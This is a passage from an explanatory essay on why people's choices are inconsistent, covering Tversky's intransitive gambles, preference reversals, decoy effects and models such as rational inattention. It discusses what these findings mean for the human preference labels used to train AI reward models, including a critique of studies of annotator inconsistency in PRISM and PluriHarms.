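| E | 11/24 | $4.00 |

He printed each prize as a number but showed each chance of winning as the black part of a disc. Each step down the table lowers the prize by 25 cents, which is obvious, and turns another 15 degrees of the disc black, which is hard to see. He therefore expected some people to choose the bigger prize when they compared neighbouring gambles, but to choose E over A, where the difference in chances is easy to see and E is worth more on average.

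Tversky invited 18 Harvard students to a preliminary session and kept the eight whose choices already leaned this way. Over five weekly sessions, each student chose between every pair of gambles 20 times, with other gambles mixed in to keep them from remembering their earlier answers. Six of the eight produced a majority cycle, a loop in which they chose each gamble over the next more than half the time. By Tversky's test, five students' cycles were too strong to be due to chance.

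One student choosing between pairs of gambles picked A over B 75% of the time, B over C 85%, C over D 80% and D over E 85%. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to those four results would predict that the student picks A over E 99.7% of the time, but the student did so only 15% of the time. Another student told Tversky that he chose the larger prize when two gambles were close and the better chance of winning when they were far apart. He did not think this would make his choices intransitive.

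Tversky had selected both the people and the gambles to produce cycles, so the rate of six out of eight does not show how common cycles are. When he gave the same gambles to 36 new students, 13 showed the pattern he had screened for. Only six did when he doubled the steps in probability between gambles.

The problem is not limited to people who ignore small differences. Tversky considered anyone who takes the difference between two options on each attribute, decides how much that difference counts, and adds up the results. He proved that with three or more attributes, such a person is certain to be transitive only if every difference counts in exact proportion to its size. An extreme case is an annotator who just counts the qualities on which each response is better. Suppose three responses have these marks out of three:

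| Response | Accuracy | Clarity | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 2 |

A beats B on accuracy and clarity, B beats C on accuracy and tone, and C beats A on clarity and tone.

### Cycles from changing preferences

A majority cycle does not prove that anyone ever held a cyclic preference. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, tell the story of a student who keeps offering his adviser a choice of two places to meet. She always picks the one closer to where she is teaching that day:

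| Day | Nearest | Next | Furthest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Alumni centre | Library | Coffee shop |
| Wednesday | Library | Coffee shop | Alumni centre |
| Friday | Coffee shop | Alumni centre | Library |

Over a term, a student chooses the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two-thirds of the time. Her preferences are transitive on any given day, but she concludes from the pattern over the term that she is irrational.

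Changing preferences can't explain every pattern, though. A single ranking can agree with at most two of the three statements "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A". So even if a person switches between rankings, the percentages for the three statements can't add up to more than 200%. This limit is called the triangle inequality. The adviser's choices add up to exactly 200%. In the earlier example where one pair of responses was hard to compare, the figures were 73%, 73% and 40%, which add up to 186%. A mixture of rankings can therefore reproduce those choices, even though no three scores can.

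Regenwetter and colleagues applied this test to Tversky's data. The student with the 15% figure slightly exceeded the limit in several loops. In the worst one, 43 of 60 choices went round the loop, where the limit allows an average of 40. Only one of the eight students exceeded the limit by more than chance could easily explain. Iverson and Falmagne had similarly found in 1985 that only one of Tversky's majority cycles was significant under the correct statistical test. Regenwetter and colleagues counted more than 600 citations of Tversky over 20 years, but fewer than 25 of this correction.

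They also repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students, using Tversky's gambles at modern prices and two new sets of gambles. Of the resulting 54 sets of choices, two went significantly over the limit, both from the same student. Chance alone could produce that many at the 5% threshold.

This defence of the students is less helpful for a reward model. The log odds around the adviser's loop still sum to 2.1 instead of 0, so no set of scores fits her choices. The model's best fit is to score all three places equally. Equal scores are a fair average, since each place is nearest on one day in three, but they are wrong on all three days.

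### Slips, changes of mind and real cycles

Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, agreed that the evidence for Tversky's cycles was weak, but argued that percentages cannot settle the question. Suppose someone chooses A over B, B over C and C over A in two-thirds of sessions, and the reverse in the rest. Their choices form a cycle in every session, yet their percentages match the adviser's. To tell the two people apart, a researcher has to look at which answers each person gave in the same session.

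The triangle inequality can also mislead in the other direction, by making transitive preferences look intransitive. Regenwetter and colleagues describe a second adviser who chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and C over A 30% of the time. The total is 210%, above the inequality's limit of 200%, so they question his rationality. Birnbaum (2021), in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, shows that random error could produce the same figures. The person may always prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, but choose wrongly 10% of the time on the first two pairs and 30% of the time on the third.

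Birnbaum measures slips by asking each question twice in one short session and assuming that the person's real preference stays the same between the two. If the chance of a slip is e, the two answers differ with probability 2e(1 − e), because they differ only if the person slips exactly once. If 18% of answers change, e is 10%. Separating out the slips lets him work out how often a person's real preferences were cyclic.

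Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, used this approach with 327 people and gambles like Tversky's, but with prizes a hundred times larger. They estimated that only about 1% had truly cyclic preferences among the three gambles they analysed. They also found evidence against Tversky's explanation that people compare gambles one attribute at a time. If people did this, an attribute that is equal in both gambles should not affect their choice. But when both gambles had a 5% chance of the larger prize, 95% of people preferred prizes of $4.25 or $3.25 to prizes of $7.25 or $1.25, and only 7% did when that chance was 95% in both. Birnbaum still suspects that some of Tversky's cycles were real and arose because neighbouring discs looked identical.

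His 2021 experiment found more cycles with a different kind of gamble. Each had three equally likely prizes, for example:

- X pays $15, $15 or $3.
- Y pays $10 whatever happens.
- Z pays $27, $5 or $5.

If the gambles are played separately, X pays more than Y two times in three, Y pays more than Z two times in three, and Z pays more than X five times in nine. Someone who always picks the more likely winner will therefore choose in a cycle, for much the same reason as the annotator who counts qualities. Birnbaum asked 24 students to make each choice 60 times over 30 short sessions, and left out two who seemed to answer at random. Seven of the other 22 had cyclic preferences at least some of the time, but only one seemed to follow the rule of picking the more likely winner throughout. Another made mostly transitive choices at first, then switched to the cycle for the last eight sessions. That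 student's choices easily satisfied the triangle inequality, so Birnbaum's complaint about percentages applies to real people as well as hypothetical ones.

Response times are another way to separate slips from real cycles. People tend to choose slowly when two options are almost equally attractive to them, which is also when they are most likely to make mistakes. If slips caused the cycles, most cycles should contain a slow choice. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, checked this in two existing experiments with gambles. On average, 54% of a person's majority cycles in one experiment and 90% in the other consisted entirely of fast choices.

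In a stricter test, they accepted that a person prefers X to Y only if, for every time limit, the person had chosen X at least as often as Y among the answers given within it. Among the loops of gambles in which every preference passed this test, an average of 19% were cyclic in the first experiment and 14% in the second. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues consider this conclusive proof that some preferences are not transitive. It is the best evidence so far, but it depends on the assumption that stronger preferences always produce faster choices, and only about a fifth of the loops in the first experiment could be tested.

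The cycles they describe as typical also run the opposite way from Tversky's. People repeatedly gave up a little money for a slightly better chance of winning, then accepted a much worse chance for a much bigger prize. So even if cycles are real, a correction that assumed Tversky's direction could make things worse. All these researchers chose gambles they thought might produce cycles, so the rates are probably higher than they would be for options not chosen for that purpose.

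### Asking the same question again

Ordinary inconsistency is much easier to find. When the 327 people in Birnbaum and Gutierrez's study saw the same pair of gambles again, they changed their answer about 16% of the time. The rate was 20% to 22% for neighbouring gambles and 7% to 17% for those further apart. This is roughly what a model based on differences in score would predict, since people should change their answers most often when two options have similar scores.

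People varied widely around the average. More than half (183) changed at most one of their ten answers, while the rest were far less reliable. In the 2021 experiment, the typical student gave the same answer 90% of the time within a session.

Over longer periods, preferences seem to drift. Birnbaum reanalyzed the choices of 18 students whom Regenwetter and colleagues had tested and found that for 15 of them, two rounds of choices agreed less the further apart they were. In his own later experiment, he concluded that 14 of 22 students had changed their real preferences, although they finished all 30 sessions within two hours. An annotator's labels may therefore agree more when given in the same minute than when given at the start and end of a shift.

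People can answer consistently and still choose badly. Birnbaum included two pairs in which one gamble was plainly better. One pair offered a choice between equal chances of $12, $12 or $8 and equal chances of $10, $10 or $7. Two students gave the same answers 99% of the time when he repeated a question, yet they chose the worse gamble every time they saw either pair. They seem to have picked whichever gamble had the narrower range of prizes.

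People may also fail to notice when someone else changes their answer. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which they found more attractive. On some trials the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the face the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Wu (2026) notes in *Aligning to Illusions* that people caught only 13% of the swaps as they happened, and often gave detailed reasons for choices they had not made. Psychologists call this choice blindness, and Wu has since found it among people comparing AI responses.

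The swap in the experiment came after the choice, so the choice itself may have been stable. The result is therefore weaker evidence against stable preferences than against relying on people's explanations to check their labels, because someone can explain a wrong label as fluently as a right one. But Wu also cites later work in which swapped faces affected what people chose afterwards, so a false belief about an earlier choice can apparently become a real preference.

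### Choosing and pricing

In these experiments, people answered the same kind of question each time. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed in 1971 that changing the kind of question can reverse people's preferences. They offered people pairs of bets with about the same average value. In one pair, the safe bet was a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot was a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. People chose between the bets in each pair, and later named a price for each bet on its own. In the first experiment, 127 of 173 people put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet.

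The economists David Grether and Charles Plott thought these preference reversals might be an artefact of careless experiments, and in 1979 they set out to discredit them. They paid some participants according to their answers, so that mistakes would cost them money. When participants chose the safe bet, they put a higher price on the long shot 56% of the time in the group without this incentive and 70% of the time in the group with it. When they chose the long shot, they put a higher price on the safe bet only 11% of the time without the incentive and 13% with it.

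Random errors can cause some reversals in both directions, and not necessarily equally often. Lichtenstein and Slovic therefore tested whether such errors could explain the pattern, using a model that Birnbaum later extended for his work on transitivity, and found that they could not. In 1990, Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman attributed only about a tenth of reversals to intransitive preferences and most of the rest to people overpricing the long shot. People seem to give the size of the prize too much weight when they name a price, because both are amounts of money.

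Giving a response a mark out of ten is more like pricing a bet than choosing between two bets. Some developers collect such marks and turn them into comparisons by counting the response with the higher mark as the winner. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer response A to response B side by side, but only 30% give A the higher mark when they rate each separately. If half the data come from each method, A wins 45% of the time and the reward model ranks B first. If three-quarters come from direct comparisons, A wins 52.5% of the time and the model ranks A first, so the ranking depends on how the developers collected the data. Reversals between marks and choices may be less common than those between prices and choices, since the 1971 bets were designed to produce reversals, but the risk is a good reason to check for them before pooling the two kinds of data.

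Collecting more labels reduces random errors but not systematic ones. If annotators slip independently 10% of the time, a majority vote of three is wrong 2.8% of the time, and a majority vote of five 0.9%. Developers can therefore mostly correct for annotators who change their answers in 16% of cases by collecting more labels. But if 70% of annotators give B the higher mark because of how the question was asked, a majority of five will favour B 84% of the time, so extra labels make the reversal look more certain. A real cycle would also remain, although the evidence for cycles is weaker and most people's choices seem to be transitive most of the time.

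## Why do people with limited time and attention choose this way?

Rieskamp, Busemeyer and Mellers (2006), in *Extending the Bounds of Rationality*, reviewed the evidence on decoys, cycles and changes of mind and argued that many of them are related, so a general theory should explain them together. Several candidate theories disagree about what people are short of (time, attention or accuracy), so they predict different departures from the logit model.

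### Stopping at good enough

Simon proposed that people set a standard, look at the options one at a time, and take the first that meets it, rather than searching for the best one. If no option meets the standard, they lower it. He called this satisficing, a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice". It saves effort because people can stop at the first good enough option, without looking at the rest or weighing options against each other.

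A satisficing annotator will often pick whichever acceptable response they read first. Suppose 60% of annotators would accept either of two responses, and the other 40% would accept only the better one. If the order is random, the better response wins 70% of the time. If the annotators get tired and 80% would accept either, the better response wins only 60% of the time, so the two would seem closer in quality although neither has changed.

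Satisficing therefore predicts strong order effects and a weaker preference for the better option. It doesn't predict the attraction effect. If the standard for a good enough response stays the same, adding a third response can make the other two less likely to be chosen, but not more likely, so regularity holds.

### Eliminating options by their features

Tversky's elimination by aspects, which he proposed to explain the similarity effect, also avoids weighing everything at once. Kohli and Jedidi (2015), in *Error Theory for Elimination by Aspects*, work through a menu of three records. Two are equally good recordings of the same Beethoven symphony, and the third is a Debussy suite. Here is the menu with some weights added:

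| Feature | Weight | Records that have it |
|---|---|---|
| Beethoven symphony | 4 | First and second |
| Debussy suite | 4 | Third |
| First orchestra | 1 | First |
| Second orchestra | 1 | Second |

The customer picks a feature with probability proportional to its weight. There is a 40% chance of picking "Beethoven symphony", which eliminates the Debussy. The customer then chooses between the orchestras, picking each Beethoven record half the time. There is also a 40% chance of starting with "Debussy suite", which leaves only the Debussy, and a 10% chance of starting with each orchestra, which leaves only that orchestra's Beethoven record. In total, the customer has a 30% chance of choosing each Beethoven record and a 40% chance of choosing the Debussy.

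If the shop has only the first Beethoven record and the Debussy, the relevant weights are 5 and 4, so the customer chooses the Beethoven 56% of the time. Adding the second Beethoven record reduces the Debussy's share only from 44% to 40%, but nearly halves the first record's share. Under the logit model, the shares would be 36% for each Beethoven record and 29% for the Debussy.

In this model, a small advantage also counts for more between similar options, because everything they share drops out. Suppose the customer likes the first orchestra more and gives it a weight of 2. The first record now beats the second 67% of the time, because both have the same symphony and only the orchestras matter. But it beats the Debussy only 60% of the time, and the second record beats the Debussy 56% of the time. The log odds around this loop sum to about 0.5 instead of 0. Similarly, one wrong date could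 count for more between two AI responses that are otherwise identical.

Elimination can't explain majority cycles, because in any pair the majority chooses the option whose features have the greater total weight. It also can't explain an attraction effect that violates regularity. Kohli and Jedidi show that the model is equivalent to giving each feature a random utility and using the features in order of utility. Each draw of utilities leads to one definite choice, so elimination is a random utility model, and such models always satisfy regularity.

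According to Exploring Economics' *the quirks of human decisions*, Tversky's own 1972 test supported the model for complicated choices, such as choosing between gambles or applicants, but not for judging numbers of dots. That makes sense, because a picture of dots has no list of features to go through.

### Evidence that builds up

Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend proposed decision field theory in 1993, and later extended it with Robert Roe to choices among more than two options. In this theory, people compare the options on one attribute at a time, and their attention shifts between attributes at random. At each moment, every option gains or loses support depending on how it compares with the others on the attribute the person is considering. The person chooses the first option whose support reaches a threshold.

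The beers from the first decoy experiment show how this works. The target and the decoy were both 80 cents cheaper than the competitor, with quality ratings 20 and 30 points lower. Suppose that 80 cents matters as much as 20 points of quality, and compare each beer with the average of the other two:

| Beer | When attention is on quality | When attention is on price | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | −5 | +10 | +2.5 |
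| Competitor | +25 | −20 | +2.5 |
| Decoy | −20 | +10 | −5 |

The target and competitor gain support equally fast on average, while the decoy falls behind. So far, there is no attraction effect. The theory adds that options inhibit one another, and that similar options do so more strongly. At each step,

new support = s × old support + momentary advantage − inhibition from the other options,

where s is how much of the old support survives. The inhibition from an option is proportional to its support. The decoy's support is negative, so subtracting its inhibition adds to the others' support. The target gets most of this boost because it is the beer most like the decoy.

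The compromise effect also comes from inhibition. The middle option competes strongly with both extremes, so support for the extremes tends to rise together when support for the middle option falls, and the two then split the choices between them. The similarity effect comes from attention. When someone is thinking about quality, all the high-quality beers gain support at once and take choices from each other. Decision field theory can produce all three effects with the same settings, but it is less clear why a decoy would sometimes make people less likely to choose the option it resembles.

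It is worth seeing what happens without the inhibition and the fading of old support. With two options, the difference in support is then a random walk that stops at a threshold on either side, and a standard result about random walks gives

log odds of A over B = (2 × threshold / variance of the steps) × average advantage of A.

This is the Bradley–Terry model with a sensitivity that depends on how long the person is willing to think. Someone who halves their threshold to save time also halves their sensitivity, so their accuracy on a choice they would have got right 88% of the time falls to 73%.

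Sensitivity also depends on the variance of support. When one response is more accurate and the other is clearer, support shifts between them as attention moves, so the variance is high and sensitivity is low. When one response is better on everything, support varies little, and a small advantage is enough to make choices nearly unanimous. Sensitivity therefore differs between pairs even if the person is equally careful with all of them, so the log odds around a loop need not sum to zero.

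The inhibition takes time to build up, so the theory predicts weaker attraction and compromise effects when people are in a hurry. *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value* (Howes, Warren and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment by Jonathan Pettibone that supports this. He gave people 2, 4, 6 or 8 seconds to view three options. With less time, both effects shrank, and people chose the target less often and the decoy and competitor more often. If context effects came from shortcuts that people use to save time, one would expect the effects to grow as time got shorter.

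### Paying for information

Decision field theory describes how attention moves, but not where it should go. Matějka and McKay (2015), in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, work out the best policy for someone when gathering information takes attention. In their model, a person has some idea of what the options might be worth, asks as many questions as seem worthwhile, and then chooses. The penalty for gathering information is λ times the expected fall in uncertainty, measured by entropy, and is proportional to the number of yes-or-no questions the person expects to need.

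The best policy gives these choice probabilities:

P(A from the menu) = p(A) × exp(v(A)/λ) / (sum of p × exp(v/λ) over everything on the menu).

Here v(A) is the true value of A, and p(A) is the default, the probability of choosing A before the person has looked into anything. In words, start with how likely the person was to choose each option, multiply by the exponential of its value divided by the cost of information, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. For two options,

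log odds of A over B = log(p(A)/p(B)) + (v(A) − v(B)) / λ.

The first term is the default, and the second is the difference in value times a sensitivity of 1/λ. The easier information is to take in, the higher the sensitivity, and the more the choice depends on the true values rather than first impressions.

For example, suppose an annotator sees a polished response and a plain one. From experience, the annotator thinks there is a 75% chance that the polished one is better, and the better response is always worth 1 more. Solving the model gives:

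| Cost of information (λ) | Chooses the polished response when it is better | Chooses the plain response when it is better |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 97% | 61% |
| 0.7 | 98% | 30% |
| above 0.91 | 100% | 0% |

When λ, the effort of reading, is 0.7, most annotators choose the polished response even when the plain one is better. Above 0.91, reading either response isn't worth the effort, so the annotator always picks the polished one. This is the best policy given that effort, though it isn't what the developer wants. The default also changes with λ, favouring the polished response 83% of the time at 0.5 and 91% at 0.7.

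If nothing distinguishes the options before the person looks, the defaults are equal and cancel out, leaving the ordinary logit model. The formula here follows from the time and attention that looking takes. Matějka and McKay regard this as a better foundation for the model than random utility, because there is no clear reason why the random part of a utility should follow the Gumbel distribution.

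When the person knows something in advance, the model departs from logit in ways that seem sensible. Someone who knows that two options are equivalent ignores one of them, so adding "feline" to a menu with "dog" and "cat" doesn't change how likely they are to choose "dog". The model can even violate regularity, the rule that adding an option never makes an existing one more likely to be chosen. Suppose someone can choose between general advice about a software bug and a fix that works only on the newest version of the software. If the newest version is uncommon, it may not be worth checking which version they have, so they take the advice. Adding a third answer that works very well on older versions but deletes the user's files on the newest one makes checking worthwhile, and anyone who finds that they have the newest version can then pick the fix they would previously have ignored.

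The simple formula depends on the model's assumption that any two questions take the same effort to answer if they reduce uncertainty by the same amount, whether they concern a response's length or an error in its reasoning. For real annotators, the error is surely harder to check. Xing treats the two-option formula as a description that the theory motivates but doesn't prove. The formula gives the probability of a choice given the facts that the annotator could discover. It doesn't directly give the average probability over all those facts, and it fails if the annotator already knows which response is better, because then they have no reason to look.

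In *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026) apply a similar rule to people who accept or reject an AI assistant's suggestions. They assume the default favours rejection more as the suggested change gets larger. A programmer might turn down a good rewrite of a whole program because checking it would take all afternoon, and accept a smaller patch that does less. The rejection then reflects the effort of checking as much as the value of the rewrite. In simulations, an assistant that allowed for this did better than one that didn't when evaluation was the bottleneck, but the simulated users followed the same assumption.

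### Context effects as good policy

If a person can't work out exactly what an option is worth, the others may provide useful clues. Howes and colleagues argue that this explains the attraction effect, and that a person who ignored the clues would make worse choices.

In the simplest version of their argument, someone has no idea whether A or B is better. All three options on the menu come from the same distribution, so any ranking of A, B and a third option D is equally likely. The person then notices that B is better than D. Of the six possible rankings, this leaves three:

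- B, A, D
- B, D, A
- A, B, D

B is better than A in two of the three cases, so the person should now choose B and will be right two times in three. The person has learned something about B from D, even though nobody would choose D.

For each menu, their full model receives a noisy estimate of each option's value and an imperfect list of which option is higher on each attribute. It then chooses the option with the highest expected value given both. In simulations with random gambles, this method earned more than using the noisy estimates alone. Decoys had no effect when the estimates had no noise, and their effect grew as noise increased.

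Howes and colleagues compared the model with choices that Douglas Wedell had collected. In one of his problems, people chose between an 83% chance of $12 and a 67% chance of $15, with a decoy that had a lower chance and a smaller prize than one of these gambles. The decoy was either a 78% chance of $10, which is worse than the first gamble, or a 62% chance of $13, which is worse than the second. In about 20% of pairs of choices, the choice switched when the decoy did. After the researchers had fitted three settings, the model matched the rates of switching and of choosing the decoy to within about 1.2 percentage points on average. It also predicted no effect for a control decoy, as Wedell had found. The fit is good, although having three adjustable settings makes a good fit easier to get. When the researchers fitted the model only to the rate of switches away from the target, it predicted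 larger attraction effects than people showed.

The same model produces compromise and similarity effects, and it explains Pettibone's results if hurried people are worse at noticing which option is higher. It does less well with options that people can see but can't choose. It predicts that such an option will hurt the option it dominates. One study of gambles found this, but in Pettibone and Wedell's study of consumer products, most of the significant effects were in the opposite direction. In one of their experiments, only 27 of the 262 people were in the group that showed the predicted pattern.

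Cycles may have a similar explanation. In *Economic irrationality is optimal during noisy decision making*, Tsetsos, Moran and colleagues (2016) asked 93 people to watch two rows of bars appear in pairs and choose the side with the higher average. The researchers propose that people give less weight to the lower bar in each pair. The three responses described earlier have marks for accuracy, clarity and tone of 3, 2 and 1; 2, 1 and 3; and 1, 3 and 2, so each totals 6. But if a person halves the lower mark in each comparison, the first response beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each by 5.5 to 4.5.

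People's choices followed this pattern. In the first experiment, Tsetsos and colleagues arranged the bars so that the options had equal totals but each won more often than the next, in a loop. People chose the more frequent winner 61% to 63% of the time. In the fourth experiment, the bars showed job candidates' scores, and 11 of 21 people had statistically significant majority cycles. Only three exceeded the stricter limit that a mixture of rankings has to satisfy, though the researchers consider that test too conservative for their task. These cycles are more convincing than Tversky's, but the researchers had again chosen the options to produce them.

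Ignoring part of the evidence can help people choose better if they make errors while adding it up. Suppose one candidate scores 3, 2 and 2 and another scores 2, 1 and 3. The first is ahead by 1. Halving the lower score in each pair raises the lead to 1.5. If the person's running total then picks up random errors with a standard deviation of 1, the chance of choosing the better candidate rises from 84% to 93%. Halving can make the choice worse when the better candidate wins fewer of the comparisons but by larger margins. A candidate with 2, 1 and 4 should beat one with 3, 2 and 1, but halving the lower scores makes them tie.

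In simulations by Tsetsos and colleagues, the benefit outweighed the drawback when there was enough of this late noise. People with more late noise also seemed to discount low scores more, with correlations of 0.52 to 0.81 across the four experiments. Showing the bars more slowly left the effect about the same, and showing more of them made it larger, so it seems annotators wouldn't overcome it with more time. But the argument holds only if the brain can't amplify all the evidence equally, which Tsetsos and colleagues accept might work better.

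### The case that they are errors

In 1993, Tversky and Simonson took the opposite view of context effects, writing that "people err by complicating rather than by simplifying the task" (quoted in Howes et al.). On this view, the decoy is irrelevant, and people would choose better if they ignored it.

The argument about rankings supports this view in the experiments that made the attraction effect famous. It assumes that the decoy, D, comes from the same source as A and B, but the researchers created the decoy by making a worse version of the target. The target would beat that decoy however good or bad the target was, so beating it is no evidence that the target is better than the competitor, and the chance that B is better than A stays at one half. People may be following a policy that works well elsewhere but doesn't help them in these experiments. Howes and colleagues also find that the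 effect depends on the environment a person has adapted to. It shrinks quickly, and eventually reverses, if high chances of winning almost always come with small prizes.

Evidence that a policy can be good for a noisy mind also doesn't show that people have adapted to their own noise. *Human noise blindness drives suboptimal cognitive inference* (2019) argues that people overlook this noise and choose worse as a result. The correlations that Tsetsos and colleagues found suggest that people do adapt, but they don't show that late noise caused people to discount the low scores.

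*Learning What to Want* (2015) suggests a way to test whether a decoy teaches people something about the target or changes how much they value it at that moment. If people learned something, they should remember it after the decoy is gone. Otherwise, they should return to their original choice. The paper argues that the decoy changes how much people value the target, citing studies in which researchers produced context effects repeatedly in the same people. But someone who makes hundreds of similar choices may not remember what each one taught them.

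*The Effect of Expected Value on Attraction Effect Preference Reversals* (Farmer, Warren and colleagues, 2016) tested choices in which one option was worth more than the other. The attraction effect remained when the choice had consequences, but disappeared when the difference in value was large. This fits a sensible person relying on weak clues only when the options seem close. But an irrational pull towards the target would also matter most when little else separated the options, so the result doesn't show whether the effect is rational.

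Both explanations may be partly right. *Noise and Bias* (2026) models people as sometimes maximising value imprecisely and sometimes using simpler shortcuts. It reports support from two experiments, though these concern other kinds of decision, such as judging probabilities. Some inconsistency needs neither explanation. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, point out that annotators usually have to choose even when they can't compare two responses, perhaps because one is kinder and the other more accurate. They may then choose differently each time, which looks like limited ability even though they simply have no preference.

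### When a correction removes information

Why people choose this way affects how their choices should be used. In *The Perception-Adjusted Luce Model*, Echenique, Saito and Tserenjigmid (2014) use violations of independence of irrelevant alternatives to infer which options people perceive first, then adjust the choice probabilities so that the logit model fits. The adjusted probabilities should be closer to what people value if context effects are errors of perception, but if the other options carry information, the adjustment may remove it.

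Suppose annotators can't tell whether response A or B is better, but can see that B is better than D. If a language model wrote all three independently from the same prompt, the argument about rankings applies, and annotators who favour B over A are right two times in three. A developer who adjusts their choices back to an even split between A and B replaces useful labels with random ones. If D is instead a copy of B with the last paragraph missing, annotators who favour B over A are right only half the time, and the adjustment removes a real bias.

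The choices could look the same in both cases. To tell the cases apart, a developer needs to know where the third response came from, or to check the choices against a more careful judgment of A and B. Keeping the comparison between B and D also helps, since a learning algorithm can then use it to make inferences about B. But if the algorithm treats the annotators' choice of B over A as separate evidence, it will count the same information twice.

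## Do such inconsistencies appear in the data used to train AI?

Annotators could be more or less consistent than the people in those experiments, because choosing between two chatbot answers is not much like choosing between gambles or beers. Most preference data can't settle this, because developers rarely ask the same person the same question twice. A few recent studies offer more direct evidence and suggest that annotators often change their answers. One of them also found a faint sign of nonzero cycle sums, which no set of scores can fit. Nobody seems to have tested whether decoys affect annotators' choices.

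### Conflicting scores

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for accidental repeats in two public datasets. In PRISM, people talk to several language models and score the answers on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, 100 people score, also out of 100, how harmful requests to an AI are. The researchers used a small language model to find pairs of prompts that had nearly the same meaning and that the same person had scored. They called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points. They found inconsistencies in 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%).

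They chose 15 points because it is about one standard deviation of the changes in an annotator's scores. That is a poor test of whether a change is unusual, because if the changes follow a bell curve around zero, about a third of them will exceed one standard deviation however steady the annotator is. But a 15-point change can still reverse a comparison. If someone scores two answers 70 and 80, raising the first score by 15 puts that answer ahead.

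The bigger problem is that Ghafouri and colleagues matched the PRISM pairs by prompt, not by answer. Only 65 of the 136 conflicting pairs have identical answers. In nearly all the others, people gave different scores to different answers, as PRISM asks them to do.

The total number of pairs is also unclear. An appendix to the same paper lists 43,933 PRISM pairs, not 683, at the same level of similarity, and 55% of them conflict. Several models often answer the same message in PRISM, so many of these pairs may also be different answers to one message. Therefore, neither 20% nor 55% is a good estimate of how often people contradict themselves.

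When the prompt, answer and model must all be the same, 44 conflicting pairs remain, and their scores differ by 35 points on average. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the prompt "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored the same correct explanation of whether you can bury a geocache (a container hidden for a treasure hunt) at 89 and 15. It is hard to think of a preference that would explain these scores.

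Ghafouri and colleagues call such answers non-attitudes. The idea comes from the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave almost random answers when asked about the same political issue months apart. Ghafouri and colleagues put 25 of the 44 pairs in this category. They classed another 14 as preferences that people made up on the spot. One of these pairs was scores of 87 and 54 for a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The answer could seem either balanced or evasive. Four more pairs looked like confusion about the task, and one looked like a real but unsettled opinion.

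These categories depend on the researchers' judgment, including whether they could imagine anyone having a stable preference about the content. They report that all 18 conflicts over greetings and similar small talk were non-attitudes, but this is almost true by their definition of a non-attitude.

The 44 pairs also can't be used to estimate how common such conflicts are, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent and don't report how many identical answers got similar scores. The conflicts would be far more worrying if there were 10 such answers than if there were 5,000. Three of the 44 pairs come from the three scores for "Hello".

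The scores may have been given close together. One of the repeated prompts is "Thank you, that sounds like very helpful advice", and both times the model gave the same reply about investing money. It seems unlikely that this happened in two separate conversations. Perhaps the person saw two identical replies together and felt they should score them differently. Such scores would still be meaningless, but they wouldn't be evidence that a preference had changed over time.

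### The same request in different words

The 673 pairs of scores in PluriHarms come from only seven pairs of requests, and most of the 100 people scored each pair. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that in four of the seven, the two requests differ in ways that should affect the scores. For example, one request is about how a school records grades and the other is about what personal details it keeps about its pupils. If someone noticed the difference and scored the two requests 15 points apart, their pair of scores counts among the 240 inconsistent cases.

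In each of the other three pairs, the two requests are much the same but worded differently. The table shows the share of people whose two scores differed by each amount.

| Subject of the requests | 15 points or less | 16 to 30 points | More than 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 89% | 6% | 5% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 63% | 14% | 22% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 58% | 18% | 24% |

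One person scored one of the reactor requests 100 and the other 0. The first is about ignoring alarms, and the second is about getting the most power while suppressing automatic shutdown. Their average scores were 80 and 65, so people tended to see the second as less harmful, perhaps because it sounds more like an engineering question. If so, part of the difference is a framing effect rather than random error.

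This is better evidence than the PRISM count, but it covers only three pairs of requests, and one researcher decided which pairs were equivalent. In addition, the annotators judged requests instead of comparing responses.

### Removing the inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that for 18.6% of prompts, filtering out the most inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict on whether the request is harmful. "Inconsistent" has a different meaning in this analysis, which doesn't use repeated questions, so the figure doesn't show that almost a fifth of the labels depend on people who contradict themselves.

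The researchers had AI models sort the requests into themes, such as self-harm or privacy. They then measured how much each person's scores varied within a theme, relative to random groups of the same person's scores. Suppose two of five requests about self-harm ask for methods and three ask how to help a friend. Someone who scores the requests for methods 90 and the others 10 can appear much more inconsistent on this measure than someone who scores all five about 95, although the first person may have read them more carefully.

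The half of annotators whose scores varied less gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency makes the data more permissive. But people who are strict about a whole theme will give all its requests high scores, which vary little, so the result may partly reflect strictness rather than stable opinions.

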